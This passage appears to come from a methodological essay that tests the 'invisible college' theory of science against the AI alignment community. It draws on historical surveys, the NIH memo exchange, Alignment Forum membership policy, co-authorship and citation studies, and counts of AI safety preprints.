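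A college of six is much smaller than Price's figure of a hundred. Roehrs's entire population was only about a hundred people, so she could not have found a core of 50 to 200 that was distinct from the research area around it. But six people are only a small team, and the first of the seven predictions would fail if the only dense groups were that small. Counting the 47 connected scientists as the college would bring it close to Price's range, but they may not have many ties to one another, because an indirect tie was enough to connect someone to the network. This evidence suggests that Price's figure is closer to the number of people a college can reach than to the number who know each other well.

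In any survey, someone will also have more contacts than everyone else. If an analyst selects the six people with the most contacts out of 101, those six will score highly on communication by definition. Their higher scores for influence would be more interesting, provided that influence played no part in the selection. A null model would show how unevenly contacts would be distributed by chance alone.

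### Two negative results

In *Communication and Work Patterns among Productive Scholars in Psycho-Educational Research*, West and Hoerr (1985) identified 62 prolific scholars by counting publications in two education journals, over ten years for one and twenty for the other. They asked these scholars who had influenced their research and whom they often discussed it with, then combined the answers with citation data. The results did not robustly support the invisible college hypothesis.

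The finding counts against the idea that the leading people in a discipline all belong to one circle. It is weaker evidence against Crane's model, which concerns a single research area. If the 62 scholars were spread evenly over ten areas, with about six in each, only about 8% of the possible pairs would work in the same area. Each scholar could then belong to an invisible college in their own area without ties to most of the others. West and Hoerr also surveyed only prolific people, so their study could not show whether such people connect researchers who publish less.

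A survey of the 60 best-known people in AI safety could run into the same problem, because it would include policy analysts, interpretability researchers and people who test models for dangerous capabilities. Even if the survey found no ties between these groups, there could still be a close college within any one of them.

Mullins (1985), in *Invisible colleges as science elites*, reported the other negative result. He looked for an elite among the scientists who advised the US government and found no sign of one in how the advisory system selected them or in how they served. The only long-term advisers were ex officio members, people who sat on a committee because of another post they held. Mullins concluded that advisory groups could not be part of the circuits that Price had described.

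Mullins did not ask advisers whom they talked to, so his study leaves open whether some of them belonged to a college in their own field. It is still a reason to be cautious about inferring an elite from appearances. The advisory committees grew slowly from 1951 to 1957, quickly until 1966, and not at all from 1967 to 1972. This is roughly the S-shaped curve that Crane explained by personal contact, but the committee system had no lasting elite. Mullins thought that the growth of the committees, together with the growing number of eligible scientists, might have made the system look as though an elite controlled it.

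### What the answers leave out

The most obvious gap in these surveys comes from people who ignore the questionnaire. Only 49% of Roehrs's scientists replied, so in about a quarter of all possible pairs neither person answered, and the survey could not detect a tie between them. Some of the 39 scientists who appeared as isolates may have been busy people with plenty of contacts.

This gap affects some people more than others. If Hana ignored the questionnaire in the example above, Ivan, Jun, Kofi and Lena would still name her, so she would stay at the centre. If Marta and Nils both ignored it, their tie would go unrecorded and they would look like isolates. A low response rate can therefore make a network look more centralised than it is, which biases the results towards the invisible college model.

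A named contact also does not show which way an idea travelled. When Jun names Hana, he may have learned from her, she may have learned from him, or they may have discussed a grant application. Smith did separate the contacts people made from those they received, and found that crystallographers in industry were generally the most active in seeking out others but received about a quarter as many contacts as those at universities. In interviews, the industry scientists said that they worked in closed environments and needed to bring in knowledge from outside. Zaltman and Köhler established direction from the dates when physicists in each region took up new research specialties. These specialties tended to spread faster from Japan to the United States and Europe than the other way, and faster from the United States to Europe than in reverse.

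It is even harder to establish whether talking changes anyone's results. Crane, Crawford and Smith all found that well-connected people publish more. Contact may make people more productive, but people who publish a lot also attract it, because others want their advice and more students ask to work with them. Smith thought that working in a group stimulated productivity. The crystallographers she studied who worked alone did have the fewest contacts, but people may also work alone because they have little interest in research that requires a team.

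Surveying a field late makes this problem worse. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) reports Crane's analysis of 25 years of publications in a sociological problem area, apparently the one she had surveyed. About a third of the innovations dated from the early stages, when only 5% of the authors had published. Anyone who surveys such an area after it has grown will reach mostly later arrivals, and the contacts they report may not have existed when the early ideas spread. Chubin quotes the sociologist David Edge's suspicion that a specialty "may have done its best work" by the time anyone studies it.

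### Alignment researchers

Nobody appears to have published a sociometric survey of alignment researchers. Community surveys such as AE Studio's of 2024 appear to ask about opinions. They could help show whether people in the field share values, as they would in an epistemic community, but not who talks to whom. Krueger's report that some researchers already work with everyone they want to talk to is suggestive, but it doesn't identify those researchers or say how many there are.

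Four of the seven predictions lack their most direct test because no survey has asked enough alignment researchers about their contacts. Such a survey could establish whether the field has a core of about 100 people, whether its productive researchers link the separate teams, how often members hear about results before publication, and how many of their contacts work outside the area. The lack of a survey also makes it harder to test the prediction about losses, which requires a map of the network from before the loss.

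Crane's even split between insiders and outsiders is a rough benchmark for openness. If a survey that drew its boundary as narrowly as hers found that alignment researchers named one another in nine cases out of ten, critics who call the community a school would have a stronger argument than they do now.

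## Records of memos, drafts and forum posts

A questionnaire captures only the contacts people remember and choose to report. When researchers exchange work through a central office or a computer system, an analyst can see who sent what without asking anyone. The earliest large example is a postal scheme for biologists in the 1960s that was much like a research forum.

### Memos by post

*The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) traces the Information Exchange Groups to January 1961. Errett Albritton, a 70-year-old administrator at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), devised them with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. A member could send the NIH "any communication whatever", such as a draft paper or a comment on somebody else's, and the NIH copied it and mailed it to the whole group at its own expense. Nobody refereed these memos. Albritton first intended the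 groups for "leading investigators", but soon anyone above the level of graduate student could join with the approval of the group's chair. Members were not supposed to cite a memo without permission, though its author could use it as evidence of having had an idea first.

Group 1 studied oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells turn food into usable energy. It began with 32 members and had 386 within four years. By the end of 1965, the whole scheme had 3,663 participants in 46 countries and had sent out 2,561 different memos.

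Group 1's membership therefore doubled about every 13 months, far faster than the scientific literature did. Many of the newcomers were probably already working on the subject, so this growth reflects how quickly researchers joined a mailing list more than how quickly the research area grew. The same caution applies to any forum's count of registered users.

In *Collaboration in an Invisible College* (1966), Price and Donald Beaver used the names on memos to trace who had worked with whom in Group 1. They found a small core of very active researchers and a much larger floating population of people whose names appeared on only a memo or two. The researchers who collaborated most also tended to produce the most. Crane later found a similar imbalance among the rural sociologists she studied.

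The way output is counted can create some of the link between collaboration and output. Suppose two biologists each do enough work for four memos a year. One writes four alone, while the other splits the work on eight with a partner. Giving every author full credit makes the second biologist's output look twice as large, but dividing credit between co-authors gives each biologist four memos. The link suggests that collaborators get more done only if it remains after credit is divided.

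"Collaboration in an Invisible College" later reappeared almost unchanged as the sixth chapter of *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, but the book's acknowledgements leave out Beaver's part in the paper. Garfield, who co-wrote the foreword, pointed out the omission two decades later in a message to a mailing list (Garfield, 2005, *Price DJD and Beaver DD. "Collaboration in an Invisible College"*).

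### Who wanted the memos

Some of the best-connected biologists at first declined to join Albritton's scheme. Francis Crick turned him down in 1961, writing that there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in his area. Crick had spent much of the previous six years circulating his own informal papers in a private network called the RNA Tie Club. Sydney Brenner also declined, saying that existing informal contacts were enough.

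The scheme was more useful to people outside the invisible college than to its members, who already had much of the same news. More than a third of the people in the scheme worked outside the United States, and Green claimed that the memos kept researchers abroad, including some in communist countries, as well informed as their North American colleagues. Green was the scheme's co-founder and keenest advocate, but his claim fits Roehrs's later finding that online discussion among sleep researchers mainly drew in people from the periphery.

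Crick's hostility had faded by October 1965, when he was proposing Brenner and others for a planned group on nucleic acids and the genetic code. He later used the group to circulate his "wobble hypothesis" about how cells read the code. More than 1,100 scientists signed up as soon as the group opened in early 1966, about as many people as McAleese estimates work in AI safety.

The memos support the prediction that results circulate before publication. According to Cobb, about 80% of the memos were articles, and journals had already accepted around a third of those. A little over half of all the memos were therefore papers that had not yet gone through peer review. Green said members received papers six months to a year before journals printed them. In surveys of members, 94% of respondents said a memo had positively influenced a research decision, though people who disliked the scheme may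 have been less likely to reply.

In most cases, however, the important memos later appeared as journal articles. Members read the results earlier, but outsiders could usually read them once they were published. Price's model predicts this pattern, which differs from the claim that alignment ideas can spread informally for years and leave few citations. Albritton had also hoped the groups would encourage debate, but Cobb found no evidence that they did.

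### How the journals ended the scheme

In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists voted by 56 to 39 to stop publishing articles that had already circulated in the immunopathology group. That September, editors from 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to reject any article that had circulated as a memo. Few biologists would give up a publication to reach a mailing list a few months earlier. In November the NIH announced that it would close the groups the following March.

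The editors said they worried about duplicate publication, copyright and the lack of review. Green thought these were excuses, and that the editors really feared for the status of their journals. The scheme was also becoming expensive. Each copy of a memo cost between 10 and 50 cents. The immunopathology group had over 600 members and produced over 300 memos in little more than a year, so it needed about 180,000 copies, costing between $18,000 and $90,000. The NIH expected the whole scheme to cost $400,000 a year by 1967.

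Only the group on interferon, a protein that cells release when a virus infects them, voted to continue. Its roughly 250 members limited memos to eight pages, printed them in reduced size and kept exchanging them until at least the late 1970s. The scheme as a whole has no archive, or even a list of the documents it produced. An idea that appeared in a memo but never became a paper is now very hard to trace.

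### Network researchers on a computer system

Linton and Sue Freeman's *A semi-visible college* (1980) describes a smaller exchange among experts on social networks, including Linton Freeman. The group used the Electronic Information Exchange System, an early computer conferencing system that offered group discussions and private messages.

UC Irvine's *Freeman's EIES Networks* reports that researchers rated their acquaintance with one another before the system arrived and again seven months afterwards. They gave 0 for a name they didn't know, 1 for someone they had heard of, 2 for someone they had met, 3 for a friend and 4 for a close personal friend. *The Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES)* dates the two rounds to January and September 1978. The ratings cover 48 people, and for 32 of them the Freemans also had counts of the messages sent. The University of Oxford's *EIES data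 sets* lists these 32 as 17 sociologists, six anthropologists, six psychologists and three mathematicians or statisticians.

The *One-mode EIES dataset (Freeman and Freeman 1979)* in manynet records 440 links from one person to another, out of a possible 992 (32 × 31). The average participant therefore wrote to about 14 of the 31 others on the system, whereas Smith's crystallographers named about seven contacts each. But a single message was enough to create a link in the Freemans' network, and sending one took little effort.

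The Freemans wrote of "structural effects" on the group, but the two rounds of ratings alone are not enough to establish that the system caused a change. Network research was a young specialty, and its members might have met at conferences or read one another's work during those months anyway. UC Irvine also codes both an unknown name and a missing reply as zero, so if someone skipped the first questionnaire and answered the second, all their old friends would look like new ones.

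The message counts allow a better test. An analyst can take pairs who gave each other the same rating in January and check whether those who exchanged many messages had grown closer by September than those who exchanged none. This would not be conclusive, since two people about to start a project together would write more often and get to know each other better.

*The Virtual College* (1996), a later study based on interviews with academic scientists in four fields, found signs that such systems led to new patterns of collaboration and more communication within existing ones, but both effects depended heavily on the kind of access people had and on the social setting. The rules of access are unusually well documented for alignment.

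### The Alignment Forum and its members

According to the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum's predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, began around 2015. The Alignment Forum opened as a test version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October. Anyone can read the site, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong, which shares its software and database.

Full membership is much more restricted. The AI Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members, according to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 set of answers for newcomers. Members could post and comment without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. To join, even people who worked on alignment for a living needed several existing members to be excited about their work. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit work for review, which the forum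 had made easier by August 2021.

A membership of 50 to 100 fits Price's range for an invisible college, but it is weak evidence for his theory. The administrators controlled the number of members and said it would not grow quickly, so it does not show how many people can keep in touch on their own. Membership is also a poor measure of activity. Several hundred people had contributed to the forum by 2021, and one administrator thought a few users did almost all the promoting.

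That administrator was replying, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, to a researcher who had applied three times without getting an answer. The administrator explained that the forum invited people and did not really process applications. A member was more like a journal editor or someone on a conference committee than an author, and needed a long record of good work and the administrators' trust. Nearly all the researchers the administrators consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum, because the discussion on such sites was usually poor.

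The applicant replied that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum, and warned that a system based on trust could look like an old boys' club. The administrator thought commenting on a journal article was the fairer comparison, since outsiders can hardly do that. Most comments by academics on LessWrong, in the administrator's view, would soon reach the forum. But another participant, who had used the forum for some time, had not known that members regularly promoted comments, and an academic with no connection to LessWrong would be even less likely to know.

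The administrators had decided that the applicant's work did not yet meet the bar. The administrator also admitted to a possible blind spot about transparency research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Much of it appeared in ordinary computer science venues, where the administrators saw less of it. A college can unintentionally drift towards being a school in this way, because the people who control admission are best at recognising work that resembles their own. But the administrator expected that the policy might change, which the leader of a school in Crane's sense would have been unlikely to say.

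The forum has been better than the NIH scheme at getting people to reply, and perhaps to argue. By 2021 it had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post. Someone who disagreed with a memo in 1965 had to write another memo and wait for the NIH to copy and mail it, while a forum comment appears at once.

In alignment, the exchange also came before any journal devoted to the field, whereas in biology established journals were able to shut down a new exchange. The founders of the alignment exchange hoped that readers' votes would do some of the work of peer review. *An Alignment Journal* now sets out a plan for such a journal. It argues that peer review in alignment is particularly fragmented, because existing journals and machine-learning conferences serve some kinds of work but leave gaps.

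### Shared drafts, chats and internal notes

Much of the discussion takes place before a post is published. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* reports that AI safety drafts shared by invitation quickly attracted long discussions. These drafts often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, including some from people who almost never wrote in public. Forum posts averaged about 4.5 comments in the forum's first three years, so ten times as many would be about 45 per draft.

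This is one person's impression of the drafts they happened to see, and some of the comments only corrected typos. But even if the true ratio were only three to one and half the private comments were trivial, a draft would still get more substantive discussion before publication than after.

Readers of the finished post miss much of the discussion of its drafts. The author may leave out a point to save space or because they disagree with it. In the second case, the post could omit the most serious objection to its argument, even though a dozen people have read that objection.

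Some of this hidden discussion is occasionally published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a draft of the company's statement about planning for artificial general intelligence, and an outside critic commented on it. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* later presented the critic's comments beside the draft and the final text so that readers could see what had changed. The critic redacted the parts of the draft that Altman asked to keep private. Here a critic and a company exchanged views before publication, which is the sort of tie between organisations that the invisible college model requires. The case may not be typical, since few drafts matter as much to people outside the company that writes them.

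People get into private channels through someone they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that everything was much easier with someone he already knew and could simply message. He had to check strangers first. Sharing an unfinished idea is presumably also easier between people who know each other, especially if its author thinks it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* points out that Conjecture, an alignment company, designed its policy mainly to contain such information. Its author wanted a system that would protect sensitive work and help researchers coordinate, but knew of none. If private sharing is hard to scale up, newcomers will have only the public channels as the field grows.

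Internal company notes are even harder for outsiders to see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company had an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts. Researchers who expected a refusal sometimes avoided a project. An analyst who relied on forum posts could conclude that a researcher lacked interest or ties when an employer's rule had kept the researcher from posting.

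| Channel | Speed | Who can read it | Who can contribute | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Exchange Group memo | Six months to a year before a journal | Group members | Group members | No central archive |
| Conference paper | About three months at best | Usually anyone | Authors who pass review | A permanent paper |
| LessWrong post | Immediate | Anyone | Registered users | A public page with comments |
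| Alignment Forum post | Immediate for members, up to a few days for others | Anyone | Members, and others whose work they or the administrators accept | A public page with comments |
| Shared draft | As soon as the author sends a link | Invited readers | Invited readers | A private file |
| Chat group or internal notes | Immediate | People in the group or company | The same people | Whatever the group or company keeps |

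The figure for conferences comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and gave it to Transformer as a reason for avoiding them.

### Whether a public college is still invisible

Price's colleges were invisible mainly because outsiders could see little of their members' letters and visits, and the members were not necessarily trying to hide anything. A group that talks in public can still be small, scattered and influential. The Freemans' phrase "semi-visible college" suits the Alignment Forum well, because anyone can read its members' arguments but only some members can decide what appears there.

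The forum's posts are public, however, so it cannot satisfy the prediction about private circulation. If alignment researchers have an invisible college in the full sense, it consists of the people who see one another's drafts. This group probably overlaps with the forum's membership, but a list of active users would omit people who comment on drafts and rarely post in public.

Those readers may also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Suppose a researcher drafts a proposal for training honest models, and five colleagues find a flaw that cannot be fixed. The researcher drops the proposal without posting it. All six now know not to try the idea again, but two years later a newcomer in another city has the same idea and spends three months finding the same flaw. The six think the field is making progress, but the newcomer can reasonably complain that nobody keeps track of failed ideas.

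Defenders and critics of alignment theory could therefore both be accurately describing the parts of the field they can see. Defenders rarely mention that any knowledge built up in private drafts helps only the people who can see them, and that some of it disappears when those people leave the field. How often this happens is unknown, because the file histories that would show it belong to the people who wrote the drafts.

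The public record is easier to study, but it supports narrower conclusions. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues grouped papers and forum posts about alignment by content and found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. Their map is now mainly of historical interest, since McAleese's estimates imply that most of today's full-time workforce arrived after 2022. It also shows which texts are similar rather than which researchers were in contact, since two people can write similar posts without ever having spoken.

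A map of who comments on whose posts would come closer to showing ties, but it would count a stranger's one-line correction as a tie and miss a year of shared drafts. Acknowledgements could reveal some of that sharing when authors thank the people who read a draft, but they are selective. An author may thank a well-known researcher for a brief remark, and a reader who thought the whole argument was wrong may prefer not to be named.

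## Co-authorship, citation and growth in published work

Published papers name their authors and list the work they cite, so an analyst can map thousands of researchers from papers alone, far more than a survey covers. But the map leaves out every contact that never led to a joint paper or a citation.

### What publication networks measure

A co-authorship network joins two people who have written a paper together. Moody argued in *The Structure of a Social Science Collaboration Network* (2004) that collaborators share ideas and techniques and influence one another's work. A citation network joins papers, and a researcher can cite someone they have never met. Moody did not count citation networks as social networks because they do not capture informal contact.

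Co-authorship maps also capture some kinds of work better than others. Moody found that sociologists were more likely to co-author if their work was quantitative. If alignment is similar, a theorist who writes alone but discusses every draft with ten colleagues will have no ties on the map, while a junior engineer on a forty-author paper will have 39. The map is therefore most likely to miss the conceptual work that critics and defenders argue about.

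Whether a co-authorship network holds together when people leave depends on its shape as well as its number of ties. If newcomers mostly write with people who already have many co-authors, the network depends on a few stars and breaks apart without them. Crane described research areas in roughly this way. If researchers mix freely across topics, ties spread more evenly and the network can stay connected without its stars, a property Moody calls structural cohesion. In a "small world" network, which has tight clusters with a few links between them, losing someone who connects two clusters may do more harm than losing a star inside one.

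Moody found a large cohesive core in the co-authorship network of sociology papers from 1963 to 1999, and it had grown steadily. Researchers' specialties affected whether they co-authored papers, but had little to do with the network positions of those who did. This shows that a well-connected field need not depend on a few stars. It does not refute Crane, because her research areas were much narrower than a whole discipline.

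### Why a college should leave citations

Price found his clusters of about 100 authors by looking at citations, without asking authors about their contacts, so dense citation was part of his evidence that invisible colleges existed. Authors also cite papers from the whole scientific literature more or less at random, but those citations do not produce clusters.

The historical colleges also left a printed record, as Crawford's well-cited core of sleep researchers and the biologists' memos show. Price's model therefore gives defenders of alignment theory reason to expect that citations of an idea will be delayed, but not that they will never come.

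Friendship should raise the number of citations within a close group. Chubin quotes Price's admission that some authors prefer to cite themselves, powerful scientists and "their special friends". A lack of citations between alignment researchers who read one another's drafts would therefore be more surprising than a lack of citations between strangers.

Defenders have a better reply, which is that analysts may be using incomplete data. Many databases of papers leave out forum posts, so a reference to a LessWrong post can go uncounted. For example, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post on "outer" and "inner" misalignment, although its own data cover only conference papers. Analysts can fix this measurement fault by including the posts.

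Some theoretical ideas do get cited. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims during testing, to a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. One example is not enough to establish how often this happens, but it makes it harder to argue that alignment theory by nature goes uncited.

Because the alignment literature is growing so fast, a tendency to cite recent papers would not be enough to show that the field has a research front. In a literature that doubles every 12 years, papers less than three years old make up about 16% of the total, so an author who gives them most of the references is clearly favouring recent work. The number of AI safety preprints has recently been doubling about every 14 months. At that rate, 83% of all papers are less than three years old, and an author who chose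 references at random would still cite mostly recent work. A better test would be whether papers on one problem cite one another, and the same few earlier papers, more than a null model predicts.

It is also too early to judge most of the literature. A count of preprints found about 7,700 AI safety papers from 2021 to 2025, 78% of them from the last two years. Under the five-year limit proposed earlier, only the papers from 2021, fewer than 5% of the total, are old enough to judge. Older theoretical work has had enough time. If no paper or post has cited an idea from 2015 by now, the delay that Price's model allows for cannot explain why.

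Citations can also show whether researchers check one another's results. Navaie read ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing an independent check runs from 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common.

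This is too strong a conclusion from ten papers that one person coded, particularly as a rate of one in four would be fairly common. A paper's own references are also an awkward place to look for checks of its claim, because it can cite only checks made before publication. Colleagues may have tried to disprove the result while it was still a shared draft, and another team may have repeated it a year later. Later papers would be more informative, because if alignment results accumulate, some of those papers should report repeating, correcting or extending earlier results.

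### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller mapped published research to find out how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased hiring software. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard any not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

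Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. Their author network contains only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, because including everyone made it too sparse to analyse.

The main result is that 83.1% of all ties joined people of the same group, a measure called homophily. Among ties that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

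Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% of ties that don't cross the divide between safety and ethics as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one or the other, but 2,328 people, just over half the network, had mixed records. The other 17% of ties also could not connect people who work exclusively on different subjects, because writing a paper together would give them the same label or make them both mixed.

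The three percentages are consistent if every author was counted on one side or the other. For each tie across the divide, 73.5% implies 2.77 ties within safety and 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 ties, or 83.1%, stay within one side. People with mixed records were probably assigned to the side their papers leaned towards.

The labels therefore come from the same papers as the ties, which inflates homophily. If Ada and Ben have each written only two papers, and wrote both together, they will have the same label whatever the papers are about. To test their result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and found much lower homophily. But shuffling can also give pairs like Ada and Ben different labels, so some of the difference would appear even if nobody preferred co-authors from their own side. A fairer test would label each member of a pair using only the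 papers they wrote without the other.

Co-authorship distances suggest a milder divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

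Roytburg and Miller also asked who connects the two sides. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many passed through the best-connected people. They compared the real network with two null models, one of which kept every tie and shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The other kept each person's number of ties but shuffled their partners.

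| Share of safety-ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

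The top 1%, about 46 people, carry a large share, 58.0%. But they would carry 52.9% even if the safety and ethics labels meant nothing, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. It comes from a network in which a few people connect almost everybody. If partners were shuffled and everyone kept the same number of co-authors, the top 1% would carry only 38.3%. The best-connected people therefore link others more than their number of co-authors can explain, as Crane's model predicts.

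The evidence that these links are fragile is weaker. Roytburg and Miller stress that the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but it also falls to zero in both null models, probably because those 100 include everyone who was in the top 1%. The top 5%'s share falls faster when partners are shuffled than in the real network.

The data also leave out much of the alignment community's work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, company reports and forum posts, and two of the largest machine-learning conferences had not yet released their 2025 papers. Researchers who have written many influential posts but no conference papers are therefore missing from the data.

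The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which are common words in machine learning. In a hand-labelled sample, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The language model then removed many irrelevant papers, and agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time. But the labels of the remaining papers still depend on the keywords, so a study of biased hiring software can be labelled as mixed because its abstract mentions validation.

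Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, drew the boundary differently, adding 1,397 papers from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers to 383 safety papers from an earlier review. The organisations include Redwood Research, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the sample should cover the forum-linked group better, though it leaves out blog posts because most lack usable records of authors and dates. They found that the wording of safety and ethics abstracts had become more similar over the years, mainly because safety abstracts had moved towards the wording of ethics abstracts. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same.

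The two studies are compatible, since people can take up the same topics without working together. For the alignment community, the choice of papers matters more than the apparent disagreement, because a collection of conference papers would put different people at the core of the published field than one that starts from safety organisations.

Even a sharp divide between safety and ethics would not show that safety researchers form an invisible college, which requires many ties among a small group of people in different teams. Homophily would be just as high if safety consisted of two hundred laboratories that had no contact with one another. Similarly, the fact that geologists rarely write papers with economists does not show that geology has an invisible college.

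The divide also does not show that the community is a school. Roytburg and Miller analysed only safety and ethics papers, and so dropped about 96,000 others. A safety researcher who had written ten papers with computer vision specialists would seem, in their data, to have no outside ties. Crane's model predicts many ties to other fields in general, so testing it would require including the dropped papers.

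### How much the most prolific people write

Under Price's square-root rule, if a field has N authors, about √N of them write half of its papers, and the number of people needed doubles with each further tenth or so of the papers. By this rule, about 98 of the 9,634 authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as writing only on safety would have written about half of that group's papers.

The figure of about 100 is almost exactly the size of an invisible college, but this is a coincidence, because the rule gives about 100 for any field with 10,000 authors, even if they have never met.

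The rule also has a poor empirical record. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out the exact pattern of productivity that would satisfy it and found no evidence for that pattern. Lotka's law, an older rule, has a better record. In its original form, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 people with one paper there are 25 with two and one with ten. Nicholls (1987), in *The Lotka Hypothesis And Bibliometric Methodology*, found that it fitted old and new data surprisingly well.

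A blog post, *Price's law is not intensive* (2021), points out that the square-root rule also stops working when a field is extended. Roytburg and Miller counted 7,264 authors who wrote only on ethics. Under the rule, 85 of them would have produced half the ethics papers, and adding the 98 in safety gives 183 people. Treating safety and ethics as one field of 16,898 authors gives 130 instead. If safety and ethics authors are about equally productive, these totals cannot both be right.

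The rule also seems to fail for safety alone. Of the 9,634 authors, 8,401 had only one paper in the collection and the other 1,233 had at least two. Everyone outside the top 98 must therefore have at least 10,671 authorships between them (8,401 × 1 + 1,135 × 2). To match that total, the top 98 would need about 109 papers each at these twelve conferences in six years. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors would not help unless the prolific authors worked in much smaller teams. If a paper counts whenever one of the 98 is among its authors, they would need about 15 papers each, provided that no two of them ever wrote together.

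The safety-only group also underrepresents prolific authors, because each additional paper gives an author another chance to match an ethics keyword and be classed as mixed. Only 13% of the safety-only authors had two or more papers, compared with 61% of the mixed authors, so many of the central people in the published field are probably in the mixed group.

Price noted that over a short period nearly every author has just one paper, and that most people who write one or two never write another. A six-year sample from twelve conferences will therefore make the field look more transient than it is. But the sample is consistent with the rural sociologists Crane studied, most of whom had also moved on after a few papers.

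### Whether growth is levelling off

A July 2026 count of papers on the preprint server arXiv gives a rough test of the S-shaped growth that Crane's model predicts. The count comes from one combined search for phrases specific to AI safety, so a paper matching several phrases counts only once.

| Year | AI safety preprints | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
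| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

Growth averaged 82% a year over the four years, a doubling time of about 14 months. Growth in the last interval looks slow compared with the previous two, and someone who expected an S-shaped curve might see the start of levelling off.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 146% to 74%. If papers appeared independently of one another, random variation would move these growth rates by only 5 to 10 percentage points. But 74% is close to the four-year average. If the field had grown at its average rate in 2025, it would have produced about 3,980 papers, only 4% more than it did. The surge in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, is more unusual than the growth in 2025.

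Crane's curve also describes the running total of papers, so the yearly number should fall only after the total passes half its ceiling. The yearly number of safety papers was still rising in 2025. It grew by 1,622, compared with 1,301 the year before. If the field is on such a curve, its total has not yet reached half its ceiling.

The answer also depends on which papers an analyst includes, as Gilbert and Woolgar warned. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, numbered 69 in 2021 and 81, 125, 257 and 657 in the next four years, so their growth rate rose every year. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's ratings, numbered 25, 43, 275, 1,010 and 1,777 over the same years, and their growth rate has fallen sharply since 2023. RLHF is now a standard method for training commercial models,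 so many of its newer authors may not think of themselves as safety researchers.

Crane studied research areas, and interpretability is closer to a research area than AI safety as a whole is. By her stages, interpretability would be in its period of rapid growth, when an invisible college should be most active. But an exponential curve and many others would also fit five rising numbers. Hagstrom raised this objection to Crane's own graphs, which covered far more years.

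With a doubling time of 14 months, the change from free growth to saturation should take three and a half years by Price's estimate. If levelling off began in 2025, it should be clear in the yearly counts by about 2029.

The number of preprints also rose almost ninefold from 2022 to 2025, while by McAleese's estimates the technical workforce only doubled, to 600. In 2025 there were more than six preprints for every full-time technical researcher, and most had several authors. Much of the growth must therefore have come from people outside the full-time workforce, such as academics who added safety to their existing topics. Personal contact with the alignment community may have recruited some of them, but many others could have followed the news or found that reviewers had become interested in safety.

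Crane had better evidence of contact between researchers than the shape of a growth curve. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer report that the most widely used innovations in the area of sociology she studied appeared to spread by personal influence, and only if highly visible scientists had taken part in them. During the area's last decade, researchers produced fewer new ideas and were slower to accept them. An analyst could look for the same pattern in alignment by tracing who took up an idea such as deceptive alignment, in what order, and whether they already knew someone who used it.

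The first 5% of authors in that area produced about a third of its innovations, more than nine times as many per person as those who followed. Some of this advantage may be automatic, because the study looked at the variables researchers used in their publications, and almost any variable is new in the first few papers on a subject.

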